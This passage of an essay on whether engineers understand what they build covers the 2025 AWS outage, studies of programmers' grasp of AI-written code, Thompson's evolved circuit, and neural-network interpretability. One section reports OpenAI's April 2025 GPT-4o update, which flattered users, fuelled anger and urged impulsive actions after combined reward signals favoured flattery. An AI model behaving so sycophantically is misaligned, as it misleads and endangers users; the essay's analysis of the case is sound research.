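Each Enactor ran as programmed. The design worked only if an Enactor finished soon after making its check and a very old plan was never in use. Both conditions had presumably held on every previous night. The designers had made the Enactors independent of one another to make the service more reliable, and this failure couldn't have occurred without that independence.

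The engineers traced the trouble to the address book within 50 minutes and restored it after a little over two and a half hours. But by then the outage had caused another failure, in the system that starts new rented computers. A manager program there keeps a "lease" on each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was out of reach, leases gradually ran out. When DynamoDB came back, the manager had so many leases to re-establish that they expired again before it could finish.

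A program can get stuck like this even when nothing in it is broken. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the manager handles 100 requests a minute, that a request is useless after five minutes, and that 2,000 arrive at once. After five minutes the manager has handled 500, and the other 1,500 have expired. A new request joins the back of the queue for each one that expires. If the manager keeps taking requests in order, the new ones will also expire before their turn, and it will work at full speed without completing any request in time.

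According to AWS, there was "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. The engineers tried several remedies before limiting incoming work and restarting some of the managers, which emptied the queues and solved the problem by 5:28 in the morning. A backlog of network settings then led an automatic health check to remove machines that were working properly, causing a third round of failures. The last services AWS counted in the main event recovered at 2:20 in the afternoon, more than fourteen hours after the event began, though repairs to some customers' databases took until the next day.

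The design was meant to keep the service available, so what the designers didn't know was relevant by their own success criteria. In Humphreys's terms, these processes were opaque to them on the evening of 19 October. The engineers soon understood the address-book failure well enough to explain it in a few paragraphs and plan a correction. They used the method Hans describes, looking inside the components until they found the cause. The outage therefore clearly shows designers lacking an understanding that nobody had ever had, but it is poor evidence that they couldn't have had it. It also suggests a limit to the defence of interfaces. Being able to inspect every layer lets engineers explain a failure, but before the failure they may have no reason to look in the right place.

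### What programmers grasp of code that AI wrote

The Enactors' programmers presumably understood each component when they wrote it. Programmers can now ask an AI system for code and use it without anyone having understood it at all. Until recently, researchers had hardly tested whether this happens. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reviewed 95 earlier experiments on code comprehension and found none that measured how well participants understood their own code.

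In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using a library new to all of them, Trio, which lets Python programs run several activities at once. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that was able to write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help. The group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

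How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the participants into six groups.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
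| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with. Still, the two people in the last row also got their code from the assistant, and they did best. If that result holds up, stopping once the code works harms understanding, rather than having a machine write it.

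The quiz tested what people had learned about Trio. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested more directly whether people understood the programs they had just produced. Its 54 participants built a web page for playing a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used a coding agent, an AI system that edits the program directly, while the others used a chatbot that gave only general guidance on syntax. They then answered questions about their own code and had to extend it without the agent. According to the summary in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, the agent's users did substantially worse on questions about what their code contained and what its parts were for. Beginners who used the agent handed in code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. People understood more when the agent had written simpler code.

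How well a program works doesn't always match how well its developer understands it. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) followed ten developers who worked with coding agents, and for eight of them the two matched. Of the other two, one produced a program that passed 112 of 136 tests but couldn't explain it, while the other explained their program well though it passed only 31. Two people can't show how common this is, but the first is a problem for de Jong and De Haro's claim that successful design always demonstrates understanding, unless they deny that this developer was designing.

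### Output and review at one company

In most companies, a second person reviews a change before it goes into the program. Review spreads knowledge as well as catching mistakes, so a person who doesn't understand a change may have a colleague who does. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to review at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

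The company reached its target. The average active developer went from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. Over the same rollout, the share of changes reviewed by at least one person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

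The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed changes because the total number of changes also grew 3.1 times. For every 100 changes at the start, about 11 had no human reviewer. By the end, those 100 had become 310, and about 99 had no human reviewer, nine times as many as before. The number that people did review also more than doubled, from 89 to about 211, so the reviewers weren't neglecting their work but had too much code to review.

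The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't go up, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. He and colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects, and that a company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects isn't typical. They also didn't measure understanding. Somebody who approves a change without comment may have read it closely, and an author may have studied the AI's code before proposing it. But the figures do show that a second person at the company became much less likely to have looked at any given piece of its program.

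Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", the group with the strongest signs of automation by AI agents. But that group's rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can account for only part of the difference.

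### Cognitive debt

The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls this loss of understanding cognitive debt. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team of students who were building a product very quickly. In the eighth week they got stuck, because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. They blamed messy code, which programmers call technical debt because shortcuts that save time now create more work later. Storey found a deeper problem, which was that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

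She calls this *cognitive debt*, the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. She identifies that understanding with Naur's "theory" of a program. Unlike technical debt, cognitive debt is in people rather than code, so a team can have a lot of it even when its program is well organised. The signs she lists include changes with unexpected results, newcomers who take a long time to become useful, and a system that only one or two people understand. She distinguishes it from *intent debt*, the lack of any written record of what the system is for and why it is the way it is. The lost union agreement in the payroll example would be intent debt.

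Storey grants that cognitive debt is older than AI, and that no single developer ever needed to understand a whole system. But she thinks the debt now builds up faster. People who write code themselves, even badly, form some idea of how it works, while people who accept code from an AI system may not. She also cites research in which people who accepted AI answers with little scrutiny became more confident even when the answers were wrong. If programmers react the same way, a team could understand its system too little without noticing.

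The word "erosion" fits the case of the retired payroll programmer better than that of code nobody has ever read. Storey's later paper *Cognitive Tours* (2026) defines cognitive debt as "the absence or erosion" of shared understanding, which covers both cases. They probably call for different remedies. People on a team that is losing its understanding can explain the system to one another before they leave, but a team that never understood the code has to study it. Storey suggests walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write.

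*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found that some developers knowingly accepted code they couldn't yet explain because it worked, intending to understand it later. When it broke, some of them returned the problem to the AI and reran their tests to see whether it was fixed. This may be a sensible way to get a program working, but it leaves the team dependent on tests, which check only what somebody thought of in advance.

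Like Rosenberg, *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) makes the standard depend on the task. It defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding it needs for present or future work. Teams don't necessarily pass this debt on to others. According to He and colleagues, a controlled experiment, *Echoes of AI* (2025), found no disadvantage for developers who had to extend code that other people had written with AI help. So such code may be as easy to understand as any other, if somebody reads it.

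### Is the person who asked for the code its designer?

When a person types a request and an AI system writes the program, the person may not have designed anything. Programmers are unsure how much credit to take. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT regarded an average of 44.6% of the code they handed in as their own, compared with 80.8% for students who had worked without AI. Eleven of the 29 ChatGPT users would have named it as the main author or a co-author.

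However, designing a program is different from writing it. Someone who asks for a payroll program that pays a leaving bonus has decided part of what it should do, and is therefore one of its designers. Similarly, on Thomasson's account, the hospital that orders a pump is one of the pump's makers. Someone who also tells the AI which database to use and how to divide up the program does more of the design, while someone who asks only for "something fun for my website" does very little.

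The comparison with the hospital is imperfect because the manufacturer's engineers together understand how the pump works. When an AI system has written code that nobody has read, the requester knows the success criteria, but there may be no one who understands how the code works.

An AI system's explanation of a program it wrote doesn't give the people on the team any understanding until they have followed it and checked it against the program. This is true even if the AI system counts as one of the designers when they pool their knowledge. One could argue that it should, since it decided how the program is put together and can often explain the code well when asked. But once the people on the team have followed and checked the explanation, they understand the program themselves, and it no longer matters who else does.

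Hans is gloomier about AI-written code, arguing that it lacks both features that make ordinary layers of software safe to rely on. No contract specifies what code a request in plain English will produce, and nobody can trace why the AI system produced it. He is right about the step from the request to the code. But the same is largely true when a manager asks a human programmer for a feature, and companies have never needed to know how the programmer's brain works to understand the resulting program. The code is in a language with fixed rules, and people can read it, run it and change it line by line. Its designers may not understand it when they deploy it, but they can still do what AWS's engineers did with the Enactors, preferably before it fails.

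## Systems produced by automated search, and whether they count as engineered

Automated search, which tries or adjusts many candidate structures and keeps those that score well, can produce things that are much harder to read than a program written by an AI system. Trained neural networks are the best-known examples. An older and smaller example is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, obtained this way in the mid-1990s.

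### Thompson's circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search for a circuit that could tell two tones apart, one at 1 kilohertz (1,000 waves a second) and the other at 10 kilohertz. The tones were square waves, which jump between a high and a low voltage. The circuit was meant to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

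Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by writing to its memory. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, each of which could perform a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours. He used only a 10 × 10 corner. Setting up that corner took 1,800 bits, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10⁵⁴².

A circuit with a clock could do the task easily by counting the ticks in each wave. Thompson supplied no clock or other outside components, and many people thought the task impossible. Each cell reacted within a few billionths of a second, but the waves lasted roughly 100,000 times longer.

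The search went as follows:

1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip in turn and fed the resulting circuit five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order.
3. It gave the circuit a score, which was roughly

   score = |average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz|

4. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. To make the other 49, it chose parents, favouring those with high scores, usually spliced two of them together, and flipped two or three bits at random.
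5. It went back to step 2.

The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the tone. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800 only brief glitches remained, and by about generation 4,100 they were gone. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000, which took two to three weeks. He was busy with another project, so the run "consumed no human time".

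Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. A program fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were needed, and some of these had no connection that could affect the circuit's output. Fixing most of the unconnected cells caused only an occasional stray pulse, but fixing one of them badly degraded the circuit, although no other cell used its output. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

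The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the laboratory had experienced during the search. When Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the windows, the output became unsteady for one of the tones. When he loaded the same string into another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another member of the final population worked almost perfectly there. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

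Human designers divide a circuit into parts they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at every level. Like Dijkstra's programmers, they rule out most possible structures so that they can reason about the rest. Thompson deliberately left out these restrictions to see what the search would find, and he attributed his circuit's strangeness to their absence. In Davidson (1997), *Creatures from primordial silicon*, an article in *New Scientist*, Thompson says "I don't have the faintest idea how it works," though he guesses that the circuit's feedback loops make delayed copies of the signal, which then interfere with the original.

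### What later analysis explained

By 1999 Thompson and a colleague had drawn the circuit as if each cell were an ordinary logic gate. They found that a high input should make the whole circuit stop changing within about 20 nanoseconds, and their measurements agreed. The input stayed high for 50 microseconds with one tone and 500 with the other, so the circuit was idle for nearly all of each pulse. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse, the output correctly indicated whether the pulse had been short or long.

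The researchers could explain what happened after the pulse. One part of the circuit began to oscillate in a way that depended on the pulse's length, and two other parts turned the first moments of this oscillation into a steady output. This relied on exact signal delays between the parts. The unconnected cells lay beside the signal paths, and interfering with those cells changed the delays.

They couldn't explain how an idle circuit could hold any trace of a pulse's length. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the effect. They ruled out several causes, including heat, and guessed that some stray part of the chip was slowly gaining or losing charge during the pulse. Nothing was circulating in the loops while the input was high, so Thompson's earlier guess about interfering copies of the signal was wrong or at least badly incomplete.

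Even this incomplete explanation was useful. The search had tested each circuit for five seconds, which is little evidence that it will still work after a month. But every high pulse returns the circuit to the same kind of stable state, so a fault is very unlikely to build up over time. The researchers learned this by studying the circuit's structure, without knowing what its timing depended on.

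Evolved circuits other than Thompson's have also been hard to understand. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved a set of oscillators and struggled to explain how even the better-behaved ones worked.

### Hillis's sorting programs

Automated search can also produce opaque systems that, unlike Thompson's circuit, don't depend on the physics of one chip. W. Daniel Hillis, a computer scientist and co-founder of a supercomputer company, had the same trouble understanding ordinary software produced this way.

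Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, searched for sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order, swapping any two that are the wrong way round. This one sorts four numbers:

1. Compare the numbers in places 1 and 2.
2. Compare places 3 and 4.
3. Compare places 1 and 3.
4. Compare places 2 and 4.
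5. Compare places 2 and 3.

It is easy to explain why this works. After the first two steps, the smallest number must be in place 1 or 3, and the largest in place 2 or 4. The next two steps move them to the ends, and the last step puts the middle two in order.

Hillis used a computer to search for a short network of comparisons that would sort 16 numbers. The shortest that people had found, in 1969, used 60 comparisons. His program bred populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, and its best network used 65. When he let the test cases evolve as well, rewarding those that the networks failed, the search found a network with 61. The search did not start from scratch, since Hillis took the first 32 comparisons in the initial population from networks that people had already devised.

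A sorting network that correctly sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort anything, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests are enough to fully check a network for 16 numbers. Hillis could therefore be certain that a network worked with no idea why.

Hillis's *Close to the Singularity* (1995) describes evolving programs that put words in alphabetical order. He says the result was perfect and more efficient than anything he could have written, but "I'm unable to tell you how it works". It isn't clear whether he means the 1990 networks or other programs. In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, he says he could see every line of his sorting programs but couldn't tell a story that explained why they sorted numbers. The four-number network has such a story, but Hillis suspects that some things that work have none. He mentions that biologists have completely mapped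 the few hundred nerve cells of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but can't explain how the worm works.

Hillis's report is good evidence that he didn't understand the programs, but much weaker evidence that nobody could. He doesn't describe any long attempt to analyse them, and Thompson's circuit seemed just as hopeless to understand until somebody made a long attempt to analyse it.

### Turing's remark about teachers

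Before anyone had built a learning machine of any size, Alan Turing (1950) proposed making an intelligent machine by writing a simple program, comparable to a child's mind, and then educating it. He described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and compared the method to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of its inner workings, but might still predict its behaviour to some extent. He thought this ignorance would be greatest in the later education of a machine that had started from a well-tested child program. Someone could therefore understand the starting program thoroughly but know little about the machine after its training. Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to have a clear picture of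 the machine's state at every moment, and manages it only "with a struggle".

### Did Thompson understand what he had designed?

The circuit is a hard case for de Jong and De Haro, who hold that successful design always demonstrates technological understanding and implies that the artefact is intelligible to its designer. Thompson got the circuit he wanted, one that distinguished two tones. He had its structure as a string of bits and could state its aim exactly, but he couldn't name the physical phenomenon that linked them. De Jong and De Haro regard choosing a phenomenon as a key creative step in design, and Thompson never chose one. They also expect a designer to be able to work out in advance how a change in the structure would alter the result. Thompson couldn't do this, and had to hold a cell constant and observe the effect to find out what it did.

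Thompson designed the circuit if a designer is anyone whose decisions fix what a system is to do. De Jong and De Haro could reply that he didn't design it. Davidson takes this view, saying that Thompson can't ask the designer how the circuit works "because there wasn't one". Thompson did not choose any of the connections, but he decided what the circuit was to do, what it could be made of and how to score the candidates. The scoring took skill. In earlier experiments he had scored only whether the output was above or below a certain voltage, and the search failed. He also had to adjust the formula so that a circuit that merely passed its input through would score zero, because the search otherwise got stuck on such circuits. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) calls artificial evolution "a design methodology for hardware".

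De Jong and De Haro define a technological artefact as a *designed* object, so it would be awkward for them to deny that Thompson's evolved circuit was designed. Thompson mentions that a circuit like his might decode data sent over a telephone line. If nobody designed that circuit, it wouldn't be a technological artefact by their definition, even while it was decoding data.

They could also weaken the criterion. A footnote says they are open to other tests of intelligibility, so they could require only that a designer foresee how changes in the *search* would affect the result. Thompson could do this to some extent. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, and expected, though he wasn't certain, that this would produce circuits that tolerated such differences. Alternatively, they could keep their test and give up the claim that every successful designer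 passes it. Either way, Thompson understood how to produce a tone detector but not how the one he produced worked.

Weakening the criterion seems better, since it doesn't require denying that Thompson had a part in making the circuit. But a designer's success would then no longer show that he or she understands the artefact. How much the gap in Thompson's understanding mattered depends on what counts as success. It mattered little for one circuit in one laboratory. But Thompson also wanted to make the method practical for engineering, which requires a circuit to work on any chip of its type. He couldn't tell from his string of bits whether his circuit would do so, and by this standard the gap in his understanding mattered.

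### "Grown, not built"

Many people say that developers grow trained neural networks rather than build them. In VandeHei and Allen's article, Mallen says "you're sort of growing it", because developers have so little control over specific behaviours. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI models are "grown rather than built". *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) describes a talk in which the physicist Barak Shoshany made the same point, because nobody at the AI companies wrote a line of code telling a model how to answer a prompt. *AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (Ruby, 2026) contrasts this with a car, in which every part is there for a reason that some engineer understood and could explain, given enough time.

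These writers use the metaphor mainly to explain why developers understand so little. But someone who thinks that engineers always understand their systems could turn it into an objection:

1. People grow the products of automated search and don't build them.
2. People engineer only what they build.
3. So these products aren't engineered, and they can't show that an engineered system may be opaque to its designers.

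None of the four writers argues for this conclusion, and Ruby still counts AI as a technological artefact. Premise 2 has some support elsewhere. Hillis calls simulated evolution "a process very different from engineering". *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* calls both kinds of process design, but it contrasts "accidental" design by such methods with deliberate design, which it identifies with engineering in the ordinary sense.

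Premise 1 is a metaphor, and it is accurate only in some respects. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a commentary on the essay in which Amodei made the remark, objects that a model is a mathematical function, not an organism, and that engineers compile its data and configure its training. Developers also wrote the whole training program, whereas nobody wrote the gardener's seed. Hillis even supplied about half of his best network in advance. But nobody chose the individual weights or connections, and the metaphor is right about that, which is what matters here.

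Premise 2 is weaker. Thompson's circuit meets all three conditions in the standard definition of an artefact. Thompson meant to make a tone detector, changed the state of a chip to get one, and had a purpose for it. He didn't intend that particular arrangement of cells, but a potter doesn't intend every ripple in a cup either. The circuit wasn't a by-product like wood shavings, since the search kept it because it did what he wanted. He also had a correct concept of a tone detector, which is all Thomasson's argument guarantees a maker will have.

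### Breeding and drug screening

The objector can reply that something may be an artefact without being engineered, as selectively bred plants and animals seem to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sperber's view that domesticated plants and animals are biological artefacts. Seedless grapes suit people who don't like pips and also spread the vine, because people who like the grapes take cuttings. Ruby counts a dog as technology, but not a wolf. Breeders shaped both grapes and dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

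Most people would hesitate to say that a breeder engineered a greyhound, which supports the objection, but this may be because the breeder started with a dog whose heart, eyes and nerves already worked. Thompson started with random bits, and his first 50 circuits couldn't do the task at all. Whatever organisation the final circuit had for telling tones apart came from selection by a test he wrote, so he has a better claim to have engineered it than a breeder has to have engineered a greyhound.

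Drug screening is a more serious problem for premise 2. In the early 1930s chemists at Bayer in Germany made one compound after another, and their colleague Gerhard Domagk tested them on infected mice. In 1932 a red dye, later sold as Prontosil, cured the mice. The chemists had planned the molecule and knew how its atoms were joined, but they didn't know how it worked. In 1935 researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris found that the body breaks the dye down and that a colourless fragment cures the infection, so the part of the molecule that made it a dye was irrelevant to the cure.

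The chemists built Prontosil in the fullest sense, and they still didn't know how it worked. Like Thompson's circuit, it was also chosen for its results. If people can build something without knowing how it works, then showing that a network was grown rather than built doesn't remove the problem.

One could object that people engineer a thing only if they planned its mechanism. That requirement would exclude both Prontosil and the circuit but, like the similar claim about makers, it would make the ordinary assumption true by definition.

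### Two products

A more promising reply is that people who use automated search make both a search procedure, which they write and understand, and whatever the search produces. Beck (2026), in *Baking a Model*, distinguishes how AI models work from "the machinery that makes a model", and compares the making to baking bread. On this view, Thompson and Hillis each engineered a search, and a company that trains a network engineers a training program. The ordinary assumption is then true of what they engineered, and only the product is opaque.

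The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't mean that only the search counts as the designer's artefact. A potter who built his own wheel is still the maker of his cups. Thompson ran the search to get a circuit, which is what a telephone company would have bought.

A designer may also understand the search itself only in part, knowing all its rules but not whether it will find anything. Thompson knew every step of his procedure, but not whether it would have succeeded with shorter tests, and he chose the rate of random changes with the help of "a little experimentation". Hillis wrote that the kinds of problem on which simulated evolution does well "are not well understood".

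The answer to the main question depends on which of these views is right:

| View of the product | What follows for designer opacity |
|---|---|
| It is an engineered artefact, and whoever set up the search designed it | Thompson's circuit is a real case of it |
| It is an artefact, but not an engineered one | The circuit shows that makers can be ignorant of what they make, but says nothing about engineers as such |
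| It is nobody's artefact | The circuit has no designers for it to be opaque to, though people who use it still have nobody to ask |
| It is the second of two products, and only the search is engineered | The circuit doesn't count, but the search may be partly opaque to its designers |

The first view fits the evidence best. Thompson set the criteria, chose the materials and devised the test, and the only reason to deny that this was engineering is that he didn't plan the mechanism.

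Even if one of the other views is right, engineers can still fail to understand parts of systems they wrote by hand, as Amazon's did before its 2025 outage. But Amazon's engineers found the first cause in under an hour, whereas the central effect in Thompson's small circuit remained unexplained after years of work. Excluding systems produced by search would therefore remove some of the best evidence that such gaps in understanding can last.

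## What the builders of neural networks understand about them

Thompson's circuit was hard to explain partly because it depended on stray physical effects that nobody could observe directly. Neural networks are much larger, but their builders have every weight on disk and can stop the computation at any point, read any number in it, change that number and run the rest again. This access hasn't been enough for them to understand the networks well.

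Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog post about its Claude models, that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

### What the builders can and can't answer

| Question about a large language model | What its builders can answer |
|---|---|
| What is its architecture, and how did they train it? | Nearly everything, since they wrote the program and chose the data |
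| What is the value of a given weight? | They can look it up |
| Would a larger model make fewer errors on average? | Usually, from past trends |
| What do these weights compute together? | Very little, except for some parts of the model |
| Why did it give this answer? | Sometimes, in outline |
| What will it do in conditions unlike any they have tested? | They can only guess |

Developers can't always predict a new model's abilities from past trends. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers make the model larger, while its scores on many particular tests jump abruptly. A developer may therefore forecast the next model's average error quite well without knowing whether it will be able to write a working program.

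Developers mostly deal with the last question in the table by testing. VandeHei and Allen write that the laboratories test a model as you would a person, by giving it a task and watching what it does. In April 2025 OpenAI tested a model in several ways and still misjudged it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

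At this stage of training, OpenAI rates the model's responses with a combination of reward signals. For this update, the developers combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

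An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the rating of a response is

rating = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user feedback

and that a frank response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.3, the frank response wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If another change raises w to 0.4, the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training would now favour flattery, although nobody had decided that it should.

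OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It released the model because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called that decision wrong. By Sunday 27 April the model's sycophancy was clear. Engineers changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

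*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI attributed the problem to the combination of changes, but called this an "early assessment". Both explanations are about the training process, and neither identifies what had changed in the model's computation. The engineers could fix the problem without knowing that, by going back to the old weights.

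OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so what they didn't know mattered by their own success criteria. But the case is weak evidence that the model was deeply opaque to them, because a suitable test would have revealed the problem before release. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy. It also decided that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when the measurements look good, and that it should give more weight to testers' impressions. These are sensible ways to learn more about what a model does, though they don't explain how it works.

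### Adding on a circle

To find out how a network works, researchers have to look for the computation in its weights. They have come closest to a complete answer with a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network was a transformer, the architecture that language models use. Transformers combine layers of ordinary nodes with *attention* layers, which move information from one position in the input to another.

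Hours on a 12-hour clock add modulo 12, so seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. You can get the same answer by adding angles. Each hour is 30° of the circle, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Their sum is 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock. Going all the way round the circle has the same effect as subtracting 12.

The network does something similar with the cosines and sines of the angles. It can combine these by two rules from school trigonometry:

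cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 240° and 210°, the rules give 0 and 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°.

To select an answer, the network gives each candidate c, at angle C, the score cos(A + B − C), which is highest when c is correct. On the clock, the correct answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 are close behind at 0.87. Adding another hand that moves 150° for every hour widens the gap. On that hand's circle, 3 still scores 1, but 2 and 4 are far from it and score −0.87. The two scores add up to 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours, and 1 for the best wrong answers, 1 and 5.

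The trained network used five such hands, although nobody had put any trigonometry into it. The hands moved 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn for each step from one number to the next. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and each number next to it about −2.

Nanda and colleagues first suspected that the network used this method because its weights and internal activity rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They then checked that the waves combined as the two rules require. A formula with only the five hands accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores for possible answers. But a pattern in a network can be a by-product that doesn't affect its answers, so they also altered the network and measured its error.

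| Change to the network | Effect on its error |
|---|---|
| Remove any one of the five hands | Rises significantly |
| Remove everything except the five hands from the final scores | Falls by 70% |
| Replace 433 of the 512 nodes with simple wave formulas | Rises by 3%, with no effect on accuracy |
| Remove the signals that carry the five hands to the output | Becomes worse than random guessing |

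The second row is especially convincing because the network did better when the researchers deleted everything their explanation left out. They claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm, which is fair as a description of the method, though 79 nodes didn't fit the formulas well enough to be included.

Knowing the mechanism also helped them explain a puzzle in the training. They had trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but did badly on the rest until about round 10,000, when its accuracy on them jumped to nearly 100%. By following the five hands through training, the researchers found that the circle method had been developing gradually since about round 1,400, and that the jump came while training was removing the memorised answers. They had no general way to predict when such a jump would occur.

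Later work showed that networks don't always add this way. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same method in a recurrent network. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that other training settings lead to different mechanisms, and that simple networks without attention use many more hands. In one alternative mechanism, nicknamed the "pizza", the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Two networks can therefore reach the same answers by different methods, and someone who tested only the answers might never notice.

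The 2025 paper proposes a single, more abstract algorithm to cover the variants. It also mentions a proof that the circle method maximizes the gap between the right answer's score and the scores of wrong answers, which may help explain why training finds it. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) still called it a challenge to reach a full theoretical understanding of how transformers do this task. Researchers can therefore know quite precisely how one network adds without knowing how networks add in general.

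### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) suggest checking researchers' claims to understand a network by seeing whether their explanation helps to prove that the network is accurate. They used small transformers trained to pick out the largest of K numbers.

Suppose that K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. You could prove how accurate the network is by running it on all of them, without understanding how it works. If you know that the network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, you could instead check that attention favours the larger number strongly enough in each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. These checks take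 far less work and still cover every input.

The shorter proof may guarantee a lower accuracy than the network achieves. A network that is right 99.9% of the time might have a provable accuracy of only 90%. So a good explanation should make the proof short and keep the guarantee close to the network's actual accuracy. It is easy to do only one of these. For example, the proof that a network is at least 0% accurate is very short.

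Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations of the network gave better guarantees. They call this evidence preliminary, and their networks were far simpler than language models. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies compounding structureless errors as a major obstacle to proving how well a network performs. A simple description of a network never matches its weights exactly, and the differences may have no pattern. Suppose the network adds up 100 numbers and the description is wrong by 0.01 about each. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the total error is typically about 0.1 (0.01 × √100).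 But a proof has to allow for the worst case, where the errors all have the same sign and add up to 1. Over several steps, these allowances compound, and the guarantee can become useless even though the network hardly ever makes a mistake.

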